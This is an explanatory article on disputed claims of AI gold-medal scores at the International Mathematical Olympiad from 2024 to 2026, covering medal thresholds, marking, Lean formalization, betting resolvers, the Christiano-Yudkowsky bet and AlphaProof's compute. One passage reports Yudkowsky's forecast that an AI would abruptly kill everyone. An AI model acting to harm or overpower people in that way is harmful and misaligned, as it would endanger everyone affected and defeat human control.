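# Disputes over AI gold-medal claims at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and how the bets on them were settled

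## What does "gold at the olympiad" mean for an AI, and who decides a bet on it?

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), held since 1959, is a yearly contest in which school students from more than a hundred countries try to solve six hard problems with full written proofs. AI researchers also use it as a test of machine reasoning, and from 2021 researchers, forecasters and traders bet on when an AI would first reach a gold-medal score. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, came one point short of gold in 2024. In 2025 both it and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported gold-level scores, and people who thought they had bet on the same event found that their bets carried different conditions. Some bets depended on how long the computer ran, and others on who marked the answers, whether humans had translated the problems first, or whether the public could download the model.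 AI systems scored full marks in 2026, so their ability to do olympiad mathematics is no longer in doubt. The disputes are about what the earlier results counted as, and they are hard to follow without knowing how the contest awards its own medals.

### The contest and its medals

Under the IMO's *General Regulations*, contestants sit two exams on consecutive days, each with three problems and lasting four and a half hours. They work alone with pens, rulers and compasses, and may not bring books, calculators or computers into the room. Each solution earns a whole number of points from zero to seven, for a maximum total of 42. Participating countries propose new problems each year, and the Jury, made up mainly of the leaders of the national teams, chooses six from a confidential shortlist. Shortly before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI (2025), a research group that tracks AI progress, explained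 that each day typically has an easy, a medium and a hard problem. Usually, very few contestants solve Problems 3 and 6.

The IMO has no fixed score for gold. After the marking, the Jury sets the medal boundaries so that at most half of the contestants get a medal (exceeding half takes a two-thirds vote) and golds, silvers and bronzes are in a ratio of about 1:2:3. Gold should therefore go to about one contestant in twelve. Since 2015 the Jury has voted on numbers and bar charts of medals without seeing which scores they correspond to. *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (Myers, 2026) explains that leaders who knew the scores might vote for the boundary that suited their own students.

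Because many contestants can tie on the same score, moving the gold threshold by one point can greatly change the number of golds. In 2024 the Jury chose a threshold of 29 points, which gave 58 golds, over another plausible one that would have given 46. In 2025 the threshold was 35, according to the IMO's *Results*, and 72 of the 630 contestants won gold, well above one in twelve. The share was that high because many contestants scored exactly 35, the equivalent of five complete solutions. vEnhance (2025), one of the contest's official markers, counted 45 of them in the blog post *IMO 2024 and 2025*. A threshold one point higher would have cut the golds to 27. In 2026 the threshold fell back to 29, and 55 of the 666 contestants won gold.

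So the score an AI needs for gold changes from year to year with how well the students do. Epoch AI objected to measuring AI by medals for this reason, since people and AI systems find different problems hard, and an exam that suits the AI but not the students gives it an easy gold. Four complete solutions earn 28 points. By Epoch AI's count, that was enough for gold in three of the ten years before 2025, but not in 2024, when DeepMind's systems scored exactly 28. A single point can matter a good deal. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) lists a gold medal for four complete solutions and one point on problem 6.

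### How the olympiad agrees a mark

At the IMO, official markers called coordinators settle each score in a meeting with the leader of the student's team, a process known as coordination. Before the exam, the coordinators try the problem themselves and write a marking scheme that sets how many points each kind of partial progress earns, and the Jury approves it. After the exam, the coordinators and the team's leaders read the student's work separately. Two coordinators then meet the leader, and usually the deputy, to try to agree on a score. If they fail, the dispute goes to the captain for that problem, then to the chief coordinator, and finally to the Jury.

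Leaders make the best honest case for their students, while coordinators try to hold everyone to the same standard. vEnhance reports that this is more amicable than it sounds, and that no dispute in 2024 came close to reaching the final Jury meeting. The coordinators had chosen a harsh marking scheme for problem 3 in 2025, and several times vEnhance had to call over the problem captain to assure a leader that it really was that strict. For problem 5 in 2024, by contrast, most scripts scored zero, one or seven, and the single point was for a specific idea named in the scheme.

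Anyone marking an AI's answers "by IMO standards" outside the olympiad lacks parts of this process. The marking schemes are supposed to stay internal. An AI has no national leader to argue for it, and unless the olympiad lends a coordinator, no marker has spent two days calibrating against a hundred other scripts. The regulations also guard against marking by people with a stake in the result. The host country supplies the coordinators, so the leaders of the country that proposed the problem take their place for the host's own students.

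### Why "AI gold" is always an equivalence

Only people can win the medals. Contestants must be under about 20, must normally be in full-time school, and must be selected by their country. Adults who sit the same paper get no award. At the 2026 contest, deputy leaders could ask to take the examination but would not count as participants.

"AI gold" therefore means that somebody has judged an AI's score high enough to have earned a human contestant gold, under rules that somebody has chosen. Google DeepMind (2024) chose two outside mathematicians to apply the IMO's point rules: Timothy Gowers, who holds the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, and Joseph Myers, whose analysis of the medal boundaries appears above. Scientific American reported their total of 28 as a silver-medal score. In 2025, three former IMO medallists marked OpenAI's answers, according to a comment quoted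 in Jiang's (2025) forum thread, *openai claiming gold medal results*. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI said its AI worked under the same conditions as the human contestants, with two sessions of 4.5 hours and no tools or internet.

DeepMind submitted its 2025 answers to the olympiad for marking. It announced its result two days after OpenAI did (Luong and Lockhart, 2025), and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score (Dawn, 2025). DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called it the first official gold-level grading of an AI, in remarks that the programmer Simon Willison collected on his blog. "Official" describes the marking, which was itself disputed, and doesn't mean that the system was a contestant.

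### Formal and informal proofs

A human contestant writes an informal proof, in ordinary language mixed with symbols, and another person judges whether it is correct. A formal proof can be written in Lean, a programming language for mathematical statements and proofs, and checked without a human marker. A small program at Lean's core, called the kernel, accepts a proof only if each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. In Lean, the claim that two even numbers have an even sum is written `theorem even_sum (a b : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) : Even (a + b)`. The brackets introduce two whole numbers and the assumption that each is even, and the statement to prove follows the last colon. A formal proof then supplies the steps for the kernel to check.

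Formalization is the work of turning a problem from ordinary language into a statement of that kind. The kernel cannot check this translation, so if the Lean version is subtly easier than the original, or otherwise different, a valid formal proof establishes the wrong thing. *The formal-imo benchmark*, a Google collection of olympiad problems in Lean, warns that even the English copies it worked from often contradict one another. In *IMO 2025 problem statements*, Myers (2025) posted Lean versions of that year's problems on the second day of the contest. He argued that any systems reporting results from Lean statements should work from one shared version so that they can be compared.

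In 2024, people translated the problems into formal language by hand before DeepMind's systems started. A tool from the start-up Axiom Math can now translate a problem from ordinary language into Lean and then look for a proof, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). Informal proofs don't need this translation, but someone has to grade them.

The type of problem also matters. In some olympiad problems contestants must prove a given statement, and in others they must find a value. In Problem 5 from 2024, a snail tries to cross a grid with a hidden monster in almost every row, and contestants must find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees success. The answer is 3. Writing "3" on its own would earn at most one point, because the marks are for giving a strategy that always works within three attempts and showing why two may fail.

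The two types are much alike on paper but differ in Lean, where a theorem has to state the claim being proved, so the finished statement of a "determine" problem includes the value. A translator who writes in the value gives away part of the solution. A translator who leaves a gap for the machine to fill also needs a rule about what may fill it, or the machine could answer by restating the question ("the smallest number of attempts that is sure to be enough"). All five of the 2025 problems outside geometry were "determine" problems.

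### Bets, markets and their resolvers

Every bet on an AI gold has written conditions for settling it as yes or no, called resolution criteria, and a person or body that applies them, called the resolver. Different kinds of bets have different resolvers.

In a private bet, the two parties write the terms and settle the bet themselves, unless they have named a judge. The best-known example here is the 2021 bet between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI risk researchers. The arrangement is flexible because two people who trust each other can agree on what they meant, but they have little to fall back on if they can't.

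Manifold is a prediction market that uses play money. One of its olympiad questions, *Open-Source AI model gets perfect IMO 2026 score?*, had ten traders at one point and stood at 46%. Any user can open a market, and its creator normally writes the criteria and resolves it, though moderators can step in. The outcome can therefore depend heavily on one person's reading of the criteria. In the comments on *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)*, a Manifold market on the 2025 contest, traders concluded that a system could apparently qualify even if its developer finished it after the olympiad, as long as the developer had not trained it on the problems. One objected that a developer could run many versions until one qualified by luck. According to the discussion, outsiders could hardly check and would be "taking the AI developer's word for it".

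Polymarket and Kalshi take bets in real money. Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange, decides outcomes itself, using the rules and sources set out in each contract. Polymarket, whose traders have mostly paid in cryptocurrency, has relied largely on an outside system called UMA. Someone proposes an outcome and puts up a deposit, others can challenge it by putting up their own, and if the disagreement persists, holders of UMA's digital token vote. Neither process involves a ruling from the olympiad, although a contract may name an olympiad announcement as evidence.

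Metaculus is a forecasting site where people enter probabilities or dates, stake nothing, and earn points for accuracy. Its staff resolve the questions. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) opened that March, has attracted 284 forecasters and can stay open until 2100. The model must be open-source, so a gold-level score from a model that its owner keeps private does not settle the question.

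### The IMO Grand Challenge rules

Several bets borrow their conditions from the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposal from researchers in AI and computer-checked mathematics. The AI receives each problem in Lean and must return a proof in Lean that Lean's kernel can check within ten minutes. It has the same time limit as human contestants, 4.5 hours for each set of three problems, but may use any amount of computing power. It gets no partial credit and may not consult the internet. Its makers must release it as open-source software before the first day of the olympiad, and it must be easy for others to rerun. The AI meets the challenge if its score would have earned a human contestant a gold medal.

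The challenge bans partial credit, so every score is a multiple of seven and a threshold of 29 is in effect a threshold of 35. An AI would therefore have needed five complete solutions in each of the years 2024, 2025 and 2026. The proposers described the rules as preliminary, and by late 2024 the project was inactive, but the bets that cited it were still open. When DeepMind announced its 2025 result, commenters in a thread started by Thaman (2025), *gdm claims gold medal*, quickly noted that the result fell outside the challenge because the model was proprietary and its proofs were not in Lean.

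Some bets refer instead to the AIMO Prize, a $10 million fund that the trading firm XTX Markets launched in November 2023. Its design principles on format are nearly the opposite, since the AI must read the problems as human contestants do and write solutions that an expert panel can mark. Entrants must also share their work publicly. But the grand prize is for a gold-equivalent performance in a competition that the organisers have approved, which need not be the IMO.

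### The claims, 2024 to 2026

Chen (2026), in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, and The Standard (2026) published the first press reports of the perfect scores in 2026. The gold threshold was 29 points in 2024, 35 in 2025 and 29 in 2026. A dash marks a detail missing from the press accounts.

| Announced | System | Score out of 42 | Time | Form of proof | Marker | Source |
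|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 July 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (Google DeepMind) | 28 | Minutes to three days per problem | Formal | Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers | Google DeepMind; Willison |
| 19 July 2025 | Experimental reasoning model (OpenAI) | 35 | Two 4.5-hour sessions | Informal | Three former IMO medallists | Jiang |
| 21 July 2025 | Gemini with Deep Think (Google DeepMind) | 35 | Two 4.5-hour sessions | Informal | IMO coordinators | Luong and Lockhart; Dawn |
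| By 22 July 2026 | dots-note-3.0 (Xiaohongshu, or RedNote) | 42 | Within a set limit | — | IMO organisers, according to the company | Chen; The Standard |
| 22 July 2026 | Celia (Huawei) | 42 | — | — | — | The Standard |
| By 23 July 2026 | Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, in a test by the investor Deedy Das | 42 each | — | — | — | The Standard |

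## What did Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky wager?

Christiano estimated an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at the olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky estimated 16%. They bet no money but agreed in advance how much credit the winner would deserve. Christiano confirmed after the 2025 contest that an AI had done it, but for more than three years their descriptions of the outcome they were betting on had differed in ways that could have changed the result of the bet.

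### A quarrel about takeoff

The olympiad came up in an argument about "takeoff", the period in which AI passes from a useful tool to something far more capable than people. Christiano had argued in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, that this would be gradual. He reasoned that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that already transforms the economy. As a test, he predicted that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, so on his view the world should look very strange well before takeoff ends.

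Yudkowsky went through the essay almost line by line on 14 September 2021. MIRI (2021), the research institute he co-founded, published the transcript on 22 November. In it, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagree about whether a nearly finished technology has nearly its full effect. Yudkowsky thought it often has almost none. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but far less than 10% of the human impact on the world. He also cited AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which added few new ideas to earlier AI but still broke the trend in playing strength. He expected economic growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI abruptly killed everyone.

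Christiano and Yudkowsky could not easily bet on human extinction, because nobody would survive to collect. In the comments under the transcript, they looked for something that could be settled sooner, and Yudkowsky suggested theorem proving. He wrote that he would not be surprised by a run of shocking headlines in 2023, followed by a win in the IMO Grand Challenge in 2024. Christiano said that a win in 2024 would surprise him at about the 1% level. When another commenter mentioned that Metaculus forecasters gave the challenge about an 8% chance of being won by 2025, Yudkowsky answered that his own probability was "at least 16%", double the Metaculus figure. He said he had not looked at any measurements of how good theorem provers were.

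Yudkowsky was not entirely happy with where the search had ended. He pointed out that he had first named several events that looked likelier on Christiano's view than on his own, including average programmers earning $10 million a year, $10 trillion spent on training one AI model, and the world economy doubling in four years before the world ends. Christiano did not expect the first at all, and expected the second only after the dangerous period had passed. He was willing to bet on fast growth, but Yudkowsky could win that bet only once the world had less than four years left. In his February 2022 post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano added that they had also looked for events that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, but had found no clean disagreement that would resolve in time. The one bet they made could therefore badly surprise only Christiano.

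### From 1% to 8%

Christiano, who had been at the IMO in 2008, first answered from memory. He soon raised his 1% for 2024 to 2%, and gave "less than 4%" for the end of 2025. Then he went through the papers from 2011 to 2020, imagining how a very impressive theorem prover would do on each. He judged gold unlikely in four of the years, tough but possible in another four, and possible in 2011 and 2015. He was mainly surprised by how often four complete solutions had been enough for gold. He wrote that he deserved to lose some points for the 4% regardless of what happened.

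Christiano worried that an AI could win gold by luck. Much olympiad geometry, inequalities in three variables, and some equations to be solved in whole numbers yield to long mechanical calculations that are easy for a computer but hopeless by hand. If an exam had several such problems and a low gold threshold, an AI could win gold even if it was helpless on everything else, and developers would have four chances, from 2022 to 2025. He therefore gave gold a probability of 8% and kept the 4% for a harder event, that an AI would solve the single hardest problem at one of those four olympiads.

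Both numbers came from a few days' thought, with no news about AI in between. Years later, in the comments on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a Manifold market about this bet, Christiano called his early figures a classic case of overestimating the difficulty of tasks in one's own field. Yudkowsky had also picked out the prediction he disagreed with most, which made an error more likely. Christiano thought that this bias, and a wish to be consistent, had kept his final number too low. He had mainly feared that a traditional theorem prover would win in a year when the gold threshold was 28 or less. He had thought it very unlikely that a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, could do hard combinatorics. This is the mathematics of counting and arranging, and each problem tends to need its own trick.

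### The "hardest problem"

Christiano set a rule for which problem would count as the hardest, to avoid arguing about it afterwards. Problem 6 normally counts, but problem 3 replaces it if problem 6 is geometry, or if problem 3 is combinatorics and problem 6 is algebra. These exceptions are meant to keep the prediction away from the types of problem that machines can solve by brute force.

The second exception applied in 2024. Epoch AI classes that year's problem 6 as algebra and problem 3 as combinatorics, so problem 3 counted as the hardest. DeepMind's AlphaProof did not solve problem 3, but it solved problem 6, which almost no student managed, with what Epoch AI describes as a long and tedious case-by-case analysis. If Christiano had simply named problem 6, he would have lost his 4% prediction, leaving the time limit aside, to the sort of solution he had been trying to exclude.

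Commenters on the February post still found problems with the procedure. One noted that the olympiad has no reason to choose problems that are hard for machines, and that problem 3 from 2005, an inequality, has a one-line proof if the proof software includes a suitable tool for sums of squares. This commenter thought an AI was more likely to solve the "hardest problem" than to win gold. Christiano largely accepted the point about inequalities. He estimated that there might be a 10% chance of an inequality being the hardest problem in one of the four years, and a 50% chance that a serious effort would then solve it. Together these give a 5% chance, which is already more than the 4% he had given for the whole event.

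Another commenter, who had won a silver medal in 2016 and sat on the jury of a similar contest in Romania, argued that winning gold was much easier than solving the hardest problem. On a typical paper, two geometry problems would give a machine 14 points, an easy combinatorics problem would bring it to 21, and one more problem in algebra or number theory would put it in reach of gold in a year with a low cutoff. A specialised program might have scored 35 on the 2015 paper without coming close to solving problem 6. Christiano agreed that gold was easier, but thought the difference was smaller. Yudkowsky had given no probability for the hardest problem, so the bet itself was about gold.

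### One bit against an eighth

In February 2022, OpenAI announced a program that had proved some competition problems in formal language. Christiano responded by restating the predictions and giving both men a last chance to change them. He listed his own probability as below 8%, and Yudkowsky's as above 16%, that an AI made before the IMO would be able to get gold in one of the years 2022 to 2025, "under time controls etc. of grand challenge".

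Yudkowsky's prediction of "above 16%" could not be scored because it did not give an exact probability. Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky would want a lot of credit for a win and asked him, if so, to name a higher figure beforehand. After emailing him, Christiano announced that he would treat the prediction as exactly 16%.

They would keep score in bits of epistemic credit. Whoever gave the higher probability to what actually happened wins the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

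- If an AI gets gold, Yudkowsky wins log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = log₂(2) = 1 bit.
- If none does, Christiano wins log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ log₂(1.095) ≈ 0.13 bit, which he rounded to an eighth.

The payoffs are so uneven because both men thought gold unlikely, and Christiano was only slightly more confident than Yudkowsky that no AI would win it. The bet is even when the true chance of gold is about 11.6%, because Yudkowsky's small chance of gaining one bit then balances his large chance of losing 0.13. At Christiano's estimate of 8%, Yudkowsky would lose about 0.04 bit on average, and at his own estimate of 16% he would gain about 0.05, so each man expected to come out ahead. A higher estimate from Yudkowsky would have raised the stakes. If he had said 30%, as one commenter did, he would have stood to win 1.9 bits or lose 0.39.

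A bit can also be read as a change in trust. Suppose an observer gives the two forecasters equal weight, then updates by Bayes' rule, multiplying each one's weight by the probability he gave to the outcome. If an AI wins gold, Yudkowsky ends up with twice Christiano's weight. If four years pass without a gold, Christiano ends up with 1.1 times Yudkowsky's. The user who opened the Manifold market turned this into a play-money bet. Each man starts with 1,000, and Christiano stakes 333 against Yudkowsky's 37. If Yudkowsky wins, he has 1,333 and Christiano has 667, a ratio of about two to one. If Christiano wins, he has 1,037 and Yudkowsky has 963.

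### How much a gold should change anyone's mind

Christiano wrote in advance how losing would change his views. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, where "transformative" usually means having effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. He would raise his probability of a hard (abrupt) takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%, because a gold would suggest that the pace of AI depends more on engineering effort and social facts than on smooth scaling. He would also move towards Yudkowsky's view that the future is hard to predict.

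Raising the probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40% doubles the odds, from 1:3 to 2:3. Christiano was therefore treating an olympiad gold as about twice as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2040 as if it doesn't. The change on hard takeoff is a little larger.

In the same post, Christiano cautioned that the bet tested an intuition about a field he had never worked in. He said it revealed little about whether trends in AI can be extrapolated, because theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate, and little about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in this one. He said a silver or bronze would change nothing. He gave that outcome a probability of about 20%, without much thought, and said Yudkowsky should get no credit for it unless he made a prediction about it too. Yudkowsky therefore got no credit for DeepMind's near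 miss in 2024.

The post originally told readers to give Yudkowsky double weight if he won. A commenter objected that this was far too strong given how little effort either man had spent on the question, and proposed a factor of 1.05 for a Yudkowsky win and 1.005 for a Christiano win. The commenter would also have given more credit for a gold in 2022 than for one in 2025, which a yes-or-no bet cannot do. Christiano moved the passage to a footnote and agreed that it was unreasonable as advice. He wrote that the bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, while people really wanted to know whose picture of AI was right.

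I find the commenter's side of this the stronger, mostly because of something else in the thread.

The objection looks stronger if, as another commenter believed, most people working in deep learning would go even higher than 16%. A gold would then vindicate a common opinion in the field as much as any view particular to Yudkowsky. Christiano guessed that most AI academics would side with him, but admitted that the point made him uneasy and that he would have preferred Yudkowsky to hold the more contrarian position. Early traders also disagreed with Christiano. One found the new Manifold market at 58% and bet it down to 40%, still far above both men's figures.

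### Two descriptions of one event

Yudkowsky gave his 16% estimate before he had taken in all the rules of the Grand Challenge. When he saw that the AI had to be open-source before the first day of the contest, he added a note calling this a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could make the prediction false even if the capability existed. He said he would stand by a probability of more than 16% for "the technical capability existing by end of 2025", but would not predict separately whether anyone would release the model. Christiano replied that he didn't care about open-sourcing either.

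They agreed to drop the rule. But Yudkowsky's new wording also moved the deadline from the eve of the contest to 31 December and no longer tied the feat to a live olympiad. His full sentence gave the example of testing the AI on past IMO problems kept out of its training data. Christiano's February post quoted the sentence only as far as "by end of 2025", then summarized both positions as being about an AI made before the IMO.

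A model finished in October 2025 that scored gold on the July paper would satisfy Yudkowsky's wording but not Christiano's. The difference matters because solutions appear online almost as soon as the exams end, and a model trained after that may have read them. One trader on Manifold expected that by December some company would say it had filtered the olympiad out of its training data, and doubted that any company could do so reliably. The open-source rule had addressed this problem by requiring developers to release the model before the exam. After the two men dropped that rule, only Christiano's "built before the IMO" excluded models trained after the exam.

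Both wordings also appeared in the market's title, which its creator changed in July 2024 from "by 2025" to "by the end of 2025". He told traders on Manifold that the end of the year would remain the deadline unless Yudkowsky said otherwise. He had set the market to resolve yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. If the two disagreed, he said, he would wait for them to confer, but one yes would be enough. Some traders reasonably complained that this tilted the market towards yes, since the more lenient judge would always decide it.

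Early in 2025 two traders on Manifold argued over whether it would count if o3-mini, a new OpenAI model, scored gold on the 2024 IMO paper without having seen it beforehand. Christiano replied that at this point he would judge only on the 2025 IMO, and that he expected Yudkowsky to agree. Another trader asked Yudkowsky how likely he was to rule on edge cases, such as a gold with an unclear computing time. Yudkowsky answered that he expected he and Christiano would work out how the debate had settled, and hoped they would write it up in enough detail for the market to use.

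### The clarifications of spring 2025

Christiano then posted a much longer set of terms in the market's comments. He did so between late March and early June 2025, at least a month before the exams of 15 and 16 July, so he could not have fitted the terms to the results. *Forecasting newsletter #6/2025* (2025), from the first days of June, links to the terms, while an earlier version of the comments, in which traders discuss a paper from late March, does not include them.

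He would concede or claim victory, he wrote on Manifold, depending on whether there was a credible public announcement that an AI built before 15 July 2025 had fully solved enough of the 2025 problems for gold. The main terms were these:

- The AI may give formal proofs in any system or informal proofs in the style expected of contestants, but for an informal answer it must settle on a single proof, which it may choose from many drafts of its own.
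- Partial credit does not count, as in the Grand Challenge.
- A company may mark its own AI's answers, and Christiano will accept its verdict if it looks defensible.
- People may formalize the problems in any reasonable way, provided that the formal version would not help a human contestant and that the AI still has to find any answer the problem asks for.
- The system has 4.5 hours for each day's problems.
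- A company may not make a hundred full attempts and report whichever one wins gold, though a system may divide its computing power among a hundred approaches and pick between them by an automatic rule.
- Before the contest the company must have written the software, have the computers in place and have chosen the settings for any attempt, and it may not adjust the system after seeing the problems.
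- If the attempt comes less than a week after the contest, Christiano will presume that the company made no such adjustment unless there are clear signs that it did, and he will become less trusting as the delay grows.

These terms are less strict than the Grand Challenge about the form of the proof and who marks it. They keep its time limit and its ban on partial credit, though Christiano added that he did not want to quibble over whether a solution earned six points or seven. That tolerance could have mattered in 2025, when the gold threshold was 35. An AI that solved five problems but lost one point for a small slip would have scored 34 and missed the official gold standard.

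The limit on attempts applied to each company separately, so if a hundred companies each made one attempt with their own computers, a single success would settle the bet.

Much of the post dealt with missing or doubtful information. If it was seriously unclear how the olympiad would have marked an answer, and the company had no defensible claim to gold, Christiano would resolve to his own probability that the AI deserved full marks on enough problems, imagining an effective team leader arguing its case. If a proof was so unlike a student's that nobody could say how the Jury would treat it, perhaps because no student could have written anything so long, he would lean towards no. If a company gave separate times for each problem, he would assume that the system had split its time equally among the problems it had not yet solved, unless it had an explicit rule for dividing the time. If a company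 published no times, he would ask for them. If it didn't answer, and the system's design seemed to benefit from very large amounts of computing, he would assume that the system had run over the limit and that the company had kept quiet for that reason. He thought this last case might come up, but he doubted that there would be disputes over marking, formalization or times for single problems.

Christiano also said that early in the 2021 conversation both men had talked about the end of 2025, and that his "less than 4%" had been for that date. When they needed a definition to bet on, he had used the Grand Challenge definition and the higher figure of 8%, and Yudkowsky had not offered another definition. Christiano preferred that definition because it was more precise and nobody would have to judge whether a model had trained on the problems. He thought he would have said 10% if an AI could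 have attempted the 2025 paper at any time until the end of the year. Against Yudkowsky's 16%, a yes would then have been worth 0.68 bit instead of one.

Christiano wrote that letting an AI try any past olympiad at any time was "obviously not what we had in mind", although Yudkowsky's 2021 comment had proposed something close to it. He objected less to a public attempt on the 2025 paper late in the year. He wrote that he wouldn't love it if Yudkowsky claimed victory based on such an attempt, but that it wouldn't be crazy, and that it would mean the two of them had not been predicting the same event. The market would probably resolve yes in that case, since Yudkowsky's word alone would be enough. Christiano asked Yudkowsky to clarify how he would judge it.

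## Does a solution found after days of computing count?

Human contestants get nine hours for the six problems, but in July 2024 Google DeepMind's systems took days. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that they solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days for the others. AlphaGeometry 2 solved problem 4 within 19 seconds of receiving it in formal language. AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, solved problems 1 and 2, as well as problem 6, which only five students solved. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

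The four complete solutions were worth 28 points, one short of gold, so nobody had to decide whether solutions that took days should count. With a fifth solution, the bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky would have depended entirely on that decision. Under the contest's limit of 4.5 hours per session, only the geometry solution would count, for a score of 7.

### What AlphaProof did for three days

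DeepMind published the method in November 2025 in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025). The method joins a neural network to a search program. The network reads an unfinished Lean proof, suggests next steps and estimates how many more the proof needs. The search program tries the suggestions, and Lean rejects any that are invalid. Before the contest, the network learned by trying to prove or disprove problems from a set of about 80 million. This training took roughly 80,000 TPU days, where a TPU day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day. DeepMind stopped this training and froze the system's settings before the olympiad released the 2024 problems.

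Four of the problems asked for an answer as well as a proof. For these, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro guessed 500 answers per problem, and AlphaProof tried for up to ten minutes to refute each one. This removed 99% of the wrong answers to problem 1 and 98% of those to problem 2, but only 7% of those to problem 6.

The days went on what Hubert and colleagues call test-time reinforcement learning, which is further training aimed at a single problem. It works as follows:

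1. Gemini writes variants of the problem in Lean, such as simpler cases, generalizations and possible intermediate steps.
2. The most promising variants become the starting points for more variants. In the published version this goes on for up to 15 rounds and yields hundreds of thousands of them.
3. A copy of AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove the variants along with the original problem.
4. The network learns from each success, which makes it better at problems of this kind, and the process stops when it proves the original.

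Each of AlphaProof's three solutions took two to three days of training after the exam began. The system trained the same way it had for weeks beforehand, but on a narrower set of problems. Only the training after the exam began counts towards the 4.5-hour limit. The earlier training is excluded, just as a student's years of practice are.

### Would more machines have been enough?

Some people who followed the 2024 result thought the time limit was incidental. Much of AlphaProof's work consists of independent attempts, so DeepMind could in principle have used more chips and finished sooner. For example, five hundred ten-minute searches on guessed answers take up to 83 hours if run one after another, but only ten minutes if run at the same time. Hubert and colleagues also mention that running independent searches in parallel shortens the wait.

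Their benchmark results give an idea of how many chips this might take. On a collection of 258 past olympiad problems, AlphaProof solved more as its average computing budget per problem grew:

| Budget per problem | Share solved |
|---|---|
| 2 TPU minutes | 33.2% |
| 12 TPU hours | 43.7% |
| 50 TPU days | 53.9% |
| 500 TPU days | 58.3% |

To fit 500 TPU days (12,000 TPU hours) into 4.5 hours, DeepMind would need about 2,700 chips for each problem. That is a lot, but it is fewer than the 4,000 chips, running for 20 days, that the paper uses to illustrate the main training run. The paper does not give the number of chips used on the 2024 problems, so there is no way to do the same calculation for the contest itself.

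The calculation also assumes that the work divides perfectly among machines. If S is the time for steps that must happen in order, and P is the time one machine would need for everything else, then n machines need about S + P/n. Adding machines shrinks only P/n. A good deal of AlphaProof's extra training must happen in order, because each round of variants grows out of the previous one, and the network has to learn from easy variants before it can prove hard ones. If S is more than 4.5 hours, no number of chips will meet the limit. DeepMind had plenty of chips and an obvious incentive to meet the limit in 2024, which suggests that a shortage of hardware was not the only problem. Hubert and colleagues write that the multi-day running times show a need for more efficient methods.

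Another, simpler objection to ignoring the time limit is that the gold threshold of 29 was based on students' scores in two 4.5-hour sessions. Given three days, many of them would have scored higher, and the threshold would probably have risen too. A score of 28 achieved over three days is therefore not directly comparable to the threshold, even though it is only one point lower.

### The program that lists every proof

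A trader on Manifold argued for a limit, writing that without one, an "AI" that merely listed the theorems of ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, would eventually solve every problem.

Such a program could write out every possible string of symbols, shortest first, and pass each to a proof checker. Every proof is a finite string, so the program would eventually find a proof if one exists, without any mathematical skill. But with an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are 50¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁶⁹⁹, strings of length 1,000. That is more than any computer could check, and an olympiad proof in Lean can run to thousands of lines.

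AlphaProof is unlike this program because it learns which steps are worth trying. Still, the example shows that solving a problem eventually is not enough to count as an achievement, and that a bet needs some limit. It gives no reason to set that limit at 4.5 hours rather than three days. Limiting only the hours would not exclude the listing program either, since with enough machines it would also finish within 4.5 hours. The trader's argument therefore supports a cap on the total amount of computing.

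### Elapsed time and total computation

Elapsed time is the time between the start and the finish, while total computation is the work of all the machines added together. One chip running for 100 hours does as much computing as 100 chips running for one hour, but only the 100 chips finish within a 4.5-hour limit.

Most of the bets limited how long an AI could take but not how much computation it could use. The IMO Grand Challenge set these terms, and Christiano's prediction shared them. The Manifold market *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* set "no other limits on the computational resources" within each 4.5-hour session. One trader defended this rule for formal proofs, arguing that efficiency doesn't matter as long as the problem is solved.

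A time limit is also more practical, because outsiders can check it much more easily than a cap on computation. The date the olympiad releases its problems is public, so a result published two days later cannot have taken three days. But chips differ in speed, companies rarely publish how many they used, and there is no agreed way to convert a student's 4.5 hours of thought into chip hours. Even with the long *Nature* paper on AlphaProof, a resolver could not apply a cap on computation to the 2024 result.

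The market's creator pointed out that a developer could still evade a limit on elapsed time by trying several versions of a system and not counting the hours spent on the earlier ones. He accepted that risk because most companies keep their models private, and a stricter test would have ruled out results he said he wanted to count, such as one like DeepMind's if it had met the time limit.

The 2025 claims met the time limit, but the running times reported by OpenAI and by Luong and Lockhart don't show how much computing the models did. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Willison, 2025) quotes DeepMind crediting "parallel thinking", in which the model explores several solutions at once and combines them. This allows more computing in the same amount of time.

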